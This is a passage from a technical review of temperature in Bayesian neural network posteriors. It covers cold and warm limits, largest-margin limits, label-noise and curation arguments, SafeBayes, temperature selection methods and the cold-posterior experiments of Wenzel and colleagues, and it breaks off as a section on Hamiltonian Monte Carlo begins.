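As T goes to 0, the exact posterior keeps only the deepest minima, while each network in a deep ensemble stops at whichever local minimum its training reaches. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that an idealised ensemble reaches each local minimum with a probability equal to the share of random starts that lead there. Suppose 70% of starts lead to a minimum with U = 5 and 30% to one with U = 0. The ensemble keeps the 70/30 split, but if the minima have equal curvature, the posterior at T = 1 already favours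 the deeper one by 148 to 1. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

A sampler that visits far fewer minima than exist behaves much like an ensemble, even above T = 0. Wild and colleagues built a toy loss with 2,000 local minima and ran three methods on it with 20 copies each: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with noise, and a version whose copies also repel each other. All three ended in the same minima, because each copy stayed near the one it first reached. On eight regression datasets, none of the three was consistently best.

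Very cold posteriors can predict well. Wenzel and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 did better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1, and better than a single network trained normally. But their classifier of film reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2, so the zero-temperature limit is not always best. Cheng and colleagues, who went down to T = 10⁻⁷, found that the effect of cooling depended strongly on how they approximated the posterior. The effect was pronounced for variational methods that treat all weights as independent and varied for a Gaussian approximation built around the MAP point.

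### Likelihood tempering moves the mode

If the temperature acts only on the likelihood, the most probable weights change with T. For a Gaussian prior with variance s², multiplying the log posterior by −T shows that these weights minimise

total cross-entropy + (T / (2s²)) · ‖θ‖²

The second term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and cooling weakens it. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives the same equivalence for linear regression, where the weight penalty added to the average squared error has coefficient T/n, with n observations and unit variances. Under full tempering the effective prior variance is T·s², so T cancels and the weight decay stays at 1/(2s²).

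The one-weight example from the previous section, with one observation of 1 and both variances equal to 1, shows the difference at both extremes.

| | T = 0.001 | T = 1 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood tempering, mean | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood tempering, variance | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Full tempering, mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full tempering, variance | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 500 |

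Ray and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the likelihood-tempered posterior tends to a point mass at the maximum-likelihood estimate as T goes to zero, even if the data determine the temperature. The prior then has no effect, which is risky when data are scarce. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that usually lands heads but lands tails on every observed flip. The maximum-likelihood estimate then rules out heads, and the posterior at any temperature above zero would predict better. If heads has probability 0.6, three flips all land tails 6.4% of the time.

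### When the model can fit every label

The point-mass result assumes that a best-fitting set of weights exists. Usually none exists when the classifier can get every training label right. For a linear classifier with two classes, labels y of +1 or −1, and margin m = y·(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)). This is above 0 for every finite margin. If w classifies every example correctly, then 2w has larger margins and a lower loss, so the loss falls towards 0 as w is scaled up but never reaches it.

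With a prior, the weights stop growing when further growth would reduce the loss by less than it reduces the log prior. At a large margin m, the tempered penalty is about exp(−m)/T, which falls below 1 only when m exceeds log(1/T). This threshold is 4.6 at T = 0.01 and 9.2 at T = 0.0001, rising by 2.3 for each tenfold decrease in T.

The simplest case has one weight w with a standard normal prior and one example with m = w. The most probable w solves w = (1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the true label.

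| T | log(1/T) | Most probable w | Probability of the true label | Standard deviation of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 7.23 | 0.9993 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.999999 | 0.26 |

The last column uses the curvature at the mode. The probability goes to 1, as it must for the posterior to approach the Dirac delta, but the standard deviation of the weight shrinks slowly, from 0.90 to 0.26 as the temperature falls by a factor of ten million. Under full tempering, the mode would stay at 0.40 and the probability at 0.60 however low the temperature, while the standard deviation would fall to 0.009 at T = 0.0001. In a real network, full tempering can still fit the labels closely, because thousands of labels together outweigh the prior at the MAP point.

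With more than one weight, the direction of w also matters, because it sets the boundary between the classes. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie) proves that as the weight penalty goes to 0, the direction of the best weights tends to that of the separator with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from its nearest training points. The penalty here is T/(2s²), so the theorem applies to the mode of the likelihood-tempered posterior as T goes to 0.

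A change of scale shows why. Write w = log(1/T)·u. The penalty for one example is then about

exp( log(1/T) · (1 − y·(u·x)) )

As T goes to 0, this term grows without bound if the margin of u is below 1 and vanishes if it is above 1. The prior penalty, log(1/T)²·‖u‖²/(2s²), grows far more slowly. The problem therefore reduces to finding the shortest u that gives every example a margin of at least 1, which is the definition of the largest-margin separator.

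This limit depends on the prior's shape but not on its variance. Rosset and colleagues cover penalties on the sum of absolute weights as well as on the sum of squares, so a Laplace prior leads to a different separator from a Gaussian one. Their theorem extends to softmax with several classes, where the margin is the smallest amount by which the true class's logit exceeds another class's. A Gaussian prior on every weight also penalises the intercept. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that penalising the intercept along with the other weights gives a different solution from the standard largest-margin separator, which does not penalise the intercept.

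The approach to this limit is slow. Suppose two directions of unit length have smallest margins of 1 and 0.8 on 50,000 training examples. In the worst case, all 50,000 examples have a margin of 1 in the better direction, while only one has a margin of 0.8 in the other. The better direction has the lower loss only when the weights are longer than about 54. With unit prior variance and T = 10⁻⁷, the most probable weights have a length of only about 24.

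As T goes to zero, posterior samples approach the direction of the largest-margin separator more slowly than the mode does. Under likelihood tempering, any direction in weight space that does not affect the training predictions keeps its full prior variance, however low T is. A large model can have many such directions, and samples then point towards the largest-margin separator only when log(1/T) is large compared with the combined length of their random components in these directions. Full tempering shrinks these components too.

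Gradient descent has a similar limit without a prior. Soudry and colleagues prove that on separable data the weights grow like log t after t steps and their direction tends to the largest-margin separator. For almost all datasets, the distance from that direction shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. They add that other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) contrasts the gradient descent result with that of Rosset and colleagues, which concerns the best weights at each penalty rather than the path an optimiser takes. In the one-weight example, gradient descent with steps of size 1 on the untempered loss would need about 740,000 steps to reach the mode for T = 10⁻⁷. A short run at a very cold temperature may therefore stop well before the posterior's mode.

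For nonlinear networks, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) cites an earlier theorem that, as the penalty vanishes, the normalised margin at the global minimum of the penalised loss tends to the largest possible value. Training may not find this minimum.

### The warm limit

As T goes to infinity, the tempered likelihood p^(1/T) goes to 1 for every set of weights, so the likelihood-tempered posterior approaches the prior. McLatchie and colleagues note that the predictions then approach the prior predictive, which is the average prediction over weights drawn from the prior. If the prior treats the C classes alike, this average is 1/C for each, although the prediction from a single draw can be confident.

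How warm the temperature must be before the data stop mattering depends on how much data there is. On 50,000 pictures in ten classes, guessing uniformly gives a total cross-entropy of about 115,000, and a perfect fit has a total of almost zero. At T = 10 the difference is still about 11,500, which is overwhelming evidence, even though the same temperature nearly erases the effect of a single label. Ray and colleagues prove for regular models that the posterior still concentrates at the maximum-likelihood estimate if T grows more slowly than the number of observations n, but generally not if T grows in proportion to n. For the posterior mean to be nearly equal to that estimate in large samples, T must grow more slowly than √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 pictures.

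Full tempering does not return to the prior as T rises. With a Gaussian prior, it is the same as likelihood tempering with a prior variance of T·s², so the weights spread out without bound, as in the regression example, where the variance is 500. In a network, weights that large tend to produce large logits, so each sampled network can be very confident while its predictions have little to do with the labels.

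## Choosing a temperature from label noise and from data

A modeller can choose a temperature using knowledge of the labels or by comparing predictions on held-out data. Knowledge of the labels helps because the temperature can partly make up for the categorical likelihood's lack of a noise parameter.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

Regression shows the effect most clearly, because exact inference is possible at every temperature. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) drew a function from a Gaussian process prior, evaluated it at 100 random inputs and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted models with the correct prior at three assumed noise levels.

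| Assumed noise | Compared with the truth | Temperature with the lowest NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten times too high | below 1 |
| 0.1 | correct | 1 |
| 0.01 | ten times too low | above 1 |

In this model, full tempering keeps the predicted mean μ and multiplies the predicted variance σ², including the noise, by T. The average loss on test points is therefore lowest at

T = average of (y − μ)² / σ²

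If the fitted curve were exactly right, the best temperature would be about 0.1²/1² = 0.01 for the model that assumes too much noise and 0.1²/0.01² = 100 for the one that assumes too little. Errors in the curve shift these values.

A model that assumes too much noise also smooths away real variation, and full tempering does not change the smoothed curve. Likelihood tempering corrects the curve too, because at T = 0.01 it changes the assumed noise variance from 1 to the true value of 0.01.

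For classification, Adlam and colleagues consider the probability that a second label for the same input would differ from the first. In a two-class model whose logits have a prior variance of 1,000, this probability is about 2% at T = 1 and 0.4% at T = 0.01. They also trained a Gaussian process classifier, whose prior matches an infinitely wide neural network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Temperatures below 1 improved its accuracy and log-likelihood.

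Their question suggests a rough way to set T. Let r be the chance that a second label would differ. For an isolated picture with a uniform prior over class probabilities, the mean probability of the observed label should then be 1 − r. Putting this into the earlier formula for T gives

T = r / (C(1 − r) − 1)

| Chance r of a different second label | T with 10 classes | T with 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
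| 1% | 0.0011 | 0.00005 |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 0.00026 |
| 20% | 0.029 | 0.0013 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.0051 |

With ten classes, T = 1 corresponds to r = 82%, far more disagreement than people show when labeling photographs of cats and trucks. In a real network, the labels of similar pictures reinforce one another, so the right temperature is probably less cold than the table suggests, but T should still be higher when labels are noisier.

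### Labels on which several people agreed

The way people collected a dataset can also suggest a temperature. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The makers of ImageNet, a much larger collection, kept an image only if several paid labellers agreed on it. Aitchison models this kind of curation in three steps:

1. S people label an image x independently. Each chooses class k with probability pₖ, which is the network's prediction.
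2. If all of them choose the same class y, the collector keeps the image with that label. The probability of this is p_y^S.
3. If anyone disagrees, the collector throws the image out. The probability of this is 1 − Σₖ pₖ^S.

The likelihood of a kept image is thus the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, which is likelihood tempering at T = 1/S. With three labellers and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, all three choose the first class with probability 0.729, all three choose the second with probability 0.001, and they disagree with probability 0.270, which adds up to 1. Wenzel and colleagues object that tempering leaves some probability unassigned, but in this model that probability belongs to the discarded images.

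Aitchison does not divide by the probability of agreement, even though every image in the finished dataset passed the test, because the collector's procedure determines which images we see as well as their labels. The joint probability of seeing an image and its label is p(x) · p_y^S, and p(x) is the same for all weights, so only the power p_y^S depends on them. Dividing would give 0.729/0.730 = 0.9986, which is the renormalised softmax again. The agreement is evidence that the boundary between the classes does not run close to that image.

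Curation also reduces label noise. If three people each mislabel 5% of images in a two-class task, and their mistakes are independent, all three choose the right label for 85.7% of images and the wrong one for 0.0125%. If only unanimous labels are kept, about 0.015% of them are wrong. This share is higher if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, for example on blurred photographs.

T = 1/S is only an approximation, because the full likelihood has another factor for each discarded image. Computing these factors requires knowing which images the collector drew from, and published datasets rarely include that information. Aitchison tested how much this matters by simulating curated data from a Gaussian process with 50 inputs. With four labellers, the best temperature stayed near 1 when he scored the predictions with the full likelihood, including the points on which the labellers disagreed.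 It fell roughly as 1/S when he left those points out of both training and testing, as is usual. So part of the benefit of cooling comes from testing on images selected as carefully as the training images, and there is less reason to cool a classifier that will be used on unfiltered images.

Aitchison also tested the idea on real images from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. He compared 12,500 randomly chosen galaxies with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, using 2,500 of each set for training. Cooling reduced the test error and the NLL by a factor of about 3 on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the random set. The curated galaxies are also easier to classify, so label noise is not the only difference between the two sets.

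Another test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The labellers were unanimous on almost half of the images. Aitchison trained on all 10,000 images and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image and far less with all 50. He acknowledges that 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as T = 0.02 would. The result therefore supports curation, but also any other explanation in which a single label counts for too little.

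### Adding wrong labels on purpose

If cold temperatures work because the labels are clean, adding noise should remove the benefit. Aitchison randomly corrupted varying proportions of the CIFAR-10 labels. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect shrank, disappeared and finally reversed, with temperatures close to 1 giving the best results. He argues that a bad prior over the weights could not explain this, since label noise should then make little difference. The experiment is good evidence that the best temperature depends on label noise, but it does not show that curation is why cold temperatures help, because a model that overestimates label noise for any other reason would behave the same way.

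Kapoor and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. For each dataset and noise level, they trained a ResNet-18 at eight temperatures: 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 3 and 10. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the accuracy and NLL at the best temperature next to those of the ordinary likelihood at T = 1.

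Tuning the temperature significantly improved the results at every noise level on both datasets, and the best temperature changed with the amount of noise. Because the grid includes T = 1, tuning cannot do worse than T = 1 on the data used to choose the temperature, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one. On Tiny ImageNet with a lot of noise, a model that builds the noise into the prior did considerably better than a tuned temperature. Tempering applies the same power to right and wrong labels, so it cannot pick out the wrong ones.

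The temperatures that work best on clean data are too cold for curation to be the only explanation. Kapoor and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results at T = 0.001, which would correspond to 1,000 unanimous labellers. Aitchison suggests that the effective number of labellers for CIFAR-10 may be above 10, which would give T just below 0.1. Training on altered copies of the images is another reason to cool. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study with very accurate sampling that found no cold posterior effect without these copies, although the datasets were just as curated.

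### Warm temperatures for a model that is wrong

Statisticians who temper a likelihood usually choose T above 1 instead, because they worry about misspecification. A model is misspecified when no parameter setting reproduces the process that generated the data. The ordinary Bayesian posterior then concentrates as data accumulate even though the model is wrong, and a warm temperature slows this.

The simplest version is the fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a constant power α below 1, so T = 1/α. At α = 0.5, 100 labels count as 50, and in a large sample the posterior is about 41% wider. Ray and colleagues note that theoretical recommendations for α depend on unknown properties of the population, so in practice people tune it on the data.

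In a coarsened posterior, the power depends on how wrong the model may be. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, condition on the data being close to what the model would produce, instead of on the exact data. They measure closeness by relative entropy, the average log-likelihood lost by using one distribution in place of another. Suppose the distance we are willing to tolerate is uncertain, with an exponential distribution of mean 1/a. The probability that it exceeds d is then exp(−a·d). With many labels, a model's distance from the data is minus its log-likelihood divided by n, up to a constant, so this probability is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power a/n. Allowing for the random variation of a finite sample changes the power to about a/(a + n), which means

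T = 1 + n/a

For a = 1,000, the mean tolerated distance is 0.001, roughly the distance between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.522. With 50,000 labels, the temperature is 51 and the labels count as about 980. The labels never count as more than 1,000, however many there are, so the posterior never narrows to a point.

SafeBayes, an algorithm by the statistician Peter Grünwald, chooses the power from the data. It rests on a condition that Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Let θ* be the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth. The condition is that, for every other θ,

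average of ( p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*) )^(1/T) ≤ 1

where the average is over the true distribution of the data. If the model is correct, this holds at T = 1. If it is wrong, the condition may hold only at warmer temperatures.

A model of a fair coin allows only two values for the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.9. The closer value is 0.2, with an average loss of 0.916 per flip, compared with 1.204 for 0.9. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for heads and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for tails. At T = 1 the average ratio is 2.31, so the condition fails. Raising the ratio to the power 0.182 brings its average down to 1, so the condition requires a temperature of at least 1/0.182 ≈ 5.5.

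Nobody knows the true distribution in practice, so SafeBayes has to use the labels:

1. Choose a power between 0 and 1.
2. Go through the labels in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the labels that came before it.
3. Compute the loss on the next label for each parameter value, average these losses over the posterior, and add the result to a running total.
4. Repeat for other powers, and choose the one with the lowest total.

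SafeBayes never selects a cold temperature because its power cannot exceed 1. It also requires computing many posteriors, 50,000 per temperature on CIFAR-10 if it updates after every label. Ng and colleagues consider methods that repeatedly recompute the posterior impractical for modern networks.

A more basic objection is that SafeBayes is designed to make the posterior settle on θ*, which does not always give the best predictions. In the coin example, settling on 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.916 per flip. A posterior with weight 4/7 on 0.2 and 3/7 on 0.9 would predict heads with the correct probability, 0.5, and reduce the loss to 0.693. SafeBayes would rate this mixture as worse than 0.2 alone, because it averages the losses of the two values (1.04) instead of taking the loss of the averaged prediction. Ng and colleagues note more generally that, for some families of models, averaged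 predictions can be closer to the truth than those of any single member.

They use this to explain why the two fields recommend opposite temperatures. Statisticians who favour warm posteriors mostly study small, noisy datasets with classical models, and care about robustness and reliable intervals for parameters. Researchers who favour cold posteriors train large networks on nearly noiseless labels and care about predictions. The recommendations conflict only if one temperature has to serve both purposes.

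### Searching over a grid

The usual way to choose a temperature is to compare several on a validation set, held out from both training and the final test. Temperatures act as multipliers, so the values should be spaced by a constant ratio. Ng and colleagues use powers 1/T of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and so on up to 1,000, which gives nine temperatures from 10 down to 0.001. If the best value is at either end of the grid, the search should continue beyond it.

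The measure used to choose the temperature has to be fixed in advance, because the best temperature for accuracy can differ from the best one for NLL or calibration error. The size of the validation set limits how finely we can distinguish temperatures. If the difference in NLL between two temperatures has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 5,000 validation images, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.004, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that either temperature is better.

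The main drawback of comparing temperatures is the computing time, since each temperature needs its own posterior. Each run by Kapoor and colleagues took about 10 hours, so eight temperatures with three seeds each take around 240 hours for one noise level on one dataset.

### Fitting the temperature together with the weights

Ng and colleagues avoid most of this cost by treating the temperature as another parameter to fit. This would fail with the raw power, whose training loss only pushes 1/T towards zero, so they fit the renormalised probabilities. With β = 1/T, these are

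p(y | x, θ, β) = p_y^β / Σₖ pₖ^β

A tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior with this likelihood and a changed prior, which contains the factor Σₖ pₖ^β for each training input. At β = 2 this factor is 1 for a certain prediction, 0.68 for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. Cooling thus combines a sharper softmax with a prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs. The method uses only the softmax part to estimate β:

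1. Start at β = 1 with randomly initialised weights.
2. Use stochastic gradient descent to maximise the renormalised log-likelihood of the training labels, updating the weights and log β together. Working with log β keeps β positive.
3. Measure the log-likelihood on a validation set about 20 times during training, and keep the β from the best point.
4. Sample the posterior at T = 1/β. The sampler starts at T = 0, raises the temperature steadily to the chosen value, and runs for a while longer before it starts collecting samples.

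For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, finding β took 35 minutes and sampling the posterior took another 327, for a total of 362. A grid of ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes, about nine times as long. The table gives the test accuracy in percent for the chosen temperature, the grid search, the ordinary posterior and a single network trained by gradient descent.

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
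|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 99.05 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| T = 1 | 99.28 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Fitted temperature | 99.38 | 89.9 | 92.8 |
| Grid search | 99.32 | 89.9 | 92.8 |

The fitted temperature performed as well as the one chosen by grid search on all three image tasks. On three small regression datasets, grid search gave slightly lower errors, and on one of them, which predicts concrete strength, T = 1 was best.

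The fitted β is much less stable than the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, its mean over five runs was 10.4 with a standard error of 9.5. One likely reason is that doubling β and halving the last layer's weights leaves the renormalised probabilities unchanged, so the fitted β depends on where the optimiser stops. Adding the log prior to the objective removes this ambiguity. When Ng and colleagues did so, the standard error of β fell from 3.06 to 0.52 on augmented CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.6 without augmentation. Accuracy and NLL were practically the same with and without the prior term. The method seems to work partly because a wide range of temperatures around 0.1 gives similar predictions.

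The theory behind the method covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the fitted β approximately maximises a lower bound on the test log-likelihood. That bound applies only to predictions that use the renormalised probabilities, but in the classification experiments the fitted temperature tended to be best for the usual average of untempered predictions. Ng and colleagues have tested the method only with Gaussian priors, and they warn that a badly tuned optimiser can give a poor estimate.

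### When the temperature depends on the data

Standard results about tempered posteriors assume a temperature fixed in advance, but grid search and joint fitting both choose it from the data. Ray and colleagues studied the effect of this choice in linear regression, where they could compute the posterior exactly. They simulated 1,000 datasets with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations, once with the correct model and once with a model that left out an important variable. The table shows how the chosen temperature changed as the number of observations n grew.

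| Method of choosing T | Correct model | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | approaches a constant | approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out squared error | approaches a constant | approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out log-likelihood | zero about half the time, otherwise grows roughly as n^0.6 | grows roughly in proportion to n |
| One split into training and test data | zero about half the time, otherwise grows roughly as n^0.6 | zero about half the time, otherwise grows roughly as n^0.6 |

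A model with one positive coefficient shows why T = 0 is so often the best choice. Raising T pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of zero. This improves the fit to the test data only if the training estimate is higher than the value that fits them best, which happens about half the time. Otherwise any pull worsens the fit, so T = 0 is best.

Ray and colleagues prove that their guarantees for temperatures that grow more slowly than n or √n also hold when T is random and depends on the data, provided that T stays close to some fixed sequence. For the half-and-half case, they prove that the posterior tends to a mixture of a Gaussian centered at the maximum-likelihood estimate and a point mass there. Someone who draws the point mass gets a posterior with no uncertainty about the parameters, even though the data are of the same kind.

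No such guarantee covers a temperature that grows in proportion to n, which was the result of selection by leave-one-out log-likelihood when the model was wrong. At such a temperature, the data carry the weight of a fixed number of observations, however large n is, so the prior's influence never disappears. For one class of models, Ray and colleagues prove that the limiting posterior has the same shape as the prior.

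Different methods can also choose very different temperatures for the same data. On samples from a US wage survey of 28,155 men, the leave-one-out log-likelihood always chose T = 0, while SafeBayes chose values close to 1. All of these results are for models with a fixed number of parameters and a unique maximum-likelihood estimate. A large network has many equivalent estimates, or none if it can classify every training example correctly.

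### When the choice hardly matters

A noisy choice of temperature does little harm if all the candidate temperatures predict equally well. Ng and colleagues work out an example in which the choice is noisy but does little harm. The data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model uses the true variance and has a standard normal prior on the mean. Under full tempering, the temperature with the lowest expected test NLL is (n·x̄)²/(n + 1), where x̄ is the sample mean. The table uses this formula with n = 100 and shows how much the loss exceeds that of the true distribution.

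| Sample mean x̄ | Best T | Excess loss at T = 1 | Excess loss at the best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00124 | 0.00122 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00488 | 0.00488 |
| 0.2 | 3.96 | 0.01944 | 0.01923 |

Although the model is correct, the best temperature varies by chance by a factor of 16 from sample to sample. Choosing the best temperature would lower the loss by at most 0.0002.

This fits the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues that the temperature stops affecting predictions as the posterior concentrates. They conclude that finding the temperature with the best predictions is an ill-defined problem because so many values are equally good. In their simulations, cross-validation on small samples mostly chose an extreme, either T = 0 or infinite T.

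Besides this concentration, the theorem assumes that the candidate temperatures lie in a fixed range that excludes zero and infinity, that parameters close together give similar predictions, and that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the best parameter value. Small samples are an exception. In the paper's coin-flipping simulations, the temperature still affected predictions on some datasets of 100 flips. Coarsened posteriors are another exception, because they never concentrate.

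Even where the theorem holds, if the best available model is miscalibrated, a tempered posterior that concentrates on it will also make miscalibrated predictions, whatever the temperature.

McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet these assumptions. Temperature can matter for these networks even with tens of thousands of labels. Ng and colleagues found that choosing T well improved accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 92.8%. Without augmentation the gain was only 0.8 points, closer to what the theorem would predict.

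A result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which Ng and colleagues cite, does cover neural networks. For large n, the average test loss of the tempered posterior is

best possible loss for the model + [ (λ − ν)/β + ν ] / n

where λ and ν are positive numbers that depend on the model and the true distribution, and ν also depends on β. For a correct classical model with d parameters, both equal d/2, so the bracket is d/2 at every temperature. For neural networks the values are generally unknown, and so is the way ν changes with temperature.

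The formula still implies that the effect of temperature disappears as n grows, but it does not give the number of labels needed. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A classical model of that size would have a correction of 270,000/(2 × 50,000) = 2.7, which is more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes. The true correction for a network may be much smaller, but with so many weights per label, a large-sample formula does not justify skipping the search for a temperature.

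## Running inference, and tracing why cooling improves predictions

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so tempering it requires an approximate algorithm. Samplers draw settings of the weights, while variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior. Cooling often improves the predictions of both, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from the algorithm, the training data or the model.

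### Temperature in a sampler

Wenzel and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling, which is training with momentum plus added noise. The temperature affects only the noise, which has a standard deviation of √(2γhT) per step, where h is the step size and γ the friction. In the long run, the sampler visits weights with density proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), so this is full tempering.

The constants h and γ follow from the usual optimiser settings. For a learning rate η, a momentum decay b and n training examples, h = √(η/n) and γ = (1 − b)·√(n/η). With 50,000 images, η = 0.1 and b = 0.98, h is 0.0014 and γ is 14. Then 2γh = 2(1 − b) = 0.04, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2·√T per step.

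| T | Noise added to the momentum | Typical momentum | Typical movement of a weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.00014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.000014 |

For likelihood tempering, we keep the noise temperature at 1 and multiply only the cross-entropy part of the gradient by 1/T. When T < 1, this makes the gradient steeper, so we need a smaller step size. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², we can instead set the noise temperature to T and the prior variance to s²/T, using the earlier conversion.

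The small batches also add noise, which does not shrink with T. If v is the variance of one weight's gradient across training images, a batch of 128 adds a variance of about 39·v to the momentum at each step, while the deliberate noise adds 0.04·T. The two are equal when v = 0.001·T. At T = 0.0001, a gradient standard deviation of 0.0003 is therefore enough to make the sampler noticeably hotter than its set temperature.

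Shrinking the step size h reduces this problem, because the variance from the batches falls with h², while the variance of the deliberately added noise falls only with h. Wenzel and colleagues therefore run the sampler in cycles that start with large steps, which explore quickly, and end with tiny ones. They keep one network from the end of each cycle. They also rescale the momentum separately for each layer, using gradients from 32 batches.

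Two measurements show whether a sampler runs at the temperature it should:

1. Without rescaling, the squared momentum averaged over all weights should equal T. For 100,000 weights at T = 1, 99% of the readings should fall between 0.988 and 1.012.
2. The product of each weight and its gradient of U, averaged over weights and over time, should also equal T.

### Temperature in a variational objective

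A variational method chooses a distribution q over the weights, usually a separate Gaussian for each, and maximises

average over q of Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − λ · KL(q ‖ prior)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q has moved from the prior. Under likelihood tempering, its weight λ equals T. Full tempering instead minimises the average of U over q minus T times the entropy of q, so cooling weakens the reward for spreading q out but leaves the pull towards the prior at full strength.

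Most code averages the loss over examples, so the divergence needs a weight of λ/n. For 50,000 images and T = 0.1, this weight is 0.000002. Adding the divergence to the average cross-entropy without dividing by n sets T to 50,000, so the labels have almost no effect on the fitted posterior.

Wenzel and colleagues found earlier papers that used weights λ of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, and another that used values from 0.00001 to 0.001. As of early 2020, they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

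### The experiments that named the effect

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posteriors of the ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and of a CNN-LSTM, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | CNN-LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1,500 | 500 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
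| Augmentation | random flips and crops | none |
| Prior on each weight | normal, variance 1 | normal, variance 1 |
| Networks in the ensemble | 27 | 7 |
| Best temperatures | below 0.1, with gains down to 0.0001 | about 0.01 to 0.2 |

At T = 1, both ensembles predicted worse than a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The comparison was fair to the ensembles on images, where the single ResNet reached 92.22% accuracy, in line with published results. On film reviews, it favoured the single network because that network's score was its best test result from any pass. The network overfitted after about ten passes.

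The authors then tested possible causes one at a time.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler runs at the wrong temperature | The two measurements above | Both agreed with the target temperature |
| The sampler never rejects a bad step | Comparison with an exact method on small networks | The two agreed, and T = 1 was best for both |
| Noise from small batches | Batches of 32 to 256 images | T below 1 was best at every size |
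| Too few networks in the ensemble | Extrapolation to an infinite ensemble | T = 1 was still worse than T below 1 |
| Sampling destroys a good starting point | Ordinary training, then 500 passes of sampling, then ordinary training again | Accuracy recovered fully |
| The Gaussian prior has the wrong scale | Several prior variances | T below 1 was best for all of them |

For the extrapolation, they fitted C + a/S + b/S² to the test loss of an ensemble of S networks. On CIFAR-10 at T = 1, the limit C as S grows was 0.341.

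The comparison with an exact method is the weakest of these tests. It used networks with ten units per layer and data generated from the model itself, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. The comparison shows that the sampler works on small networks, but only the temperature measurements are evidence of its accuracy on a ResNet.

That left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the prior tended to favour the same few classes for every image, which is implausible for photographs. The best temperature also fell as a fully connected network got wider or deeper. To test the likelihood, the researchers removed batch normalisation, which makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, along with other departures from a proper likelihood. They called the result slightly inconclusive but judged that cooling still improved predictions.

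### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) interpret the same experiment differently in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They point out that T = 1 was already near the best temperature for the ResNet when data augmentation was off and batch normalisation was replaced.

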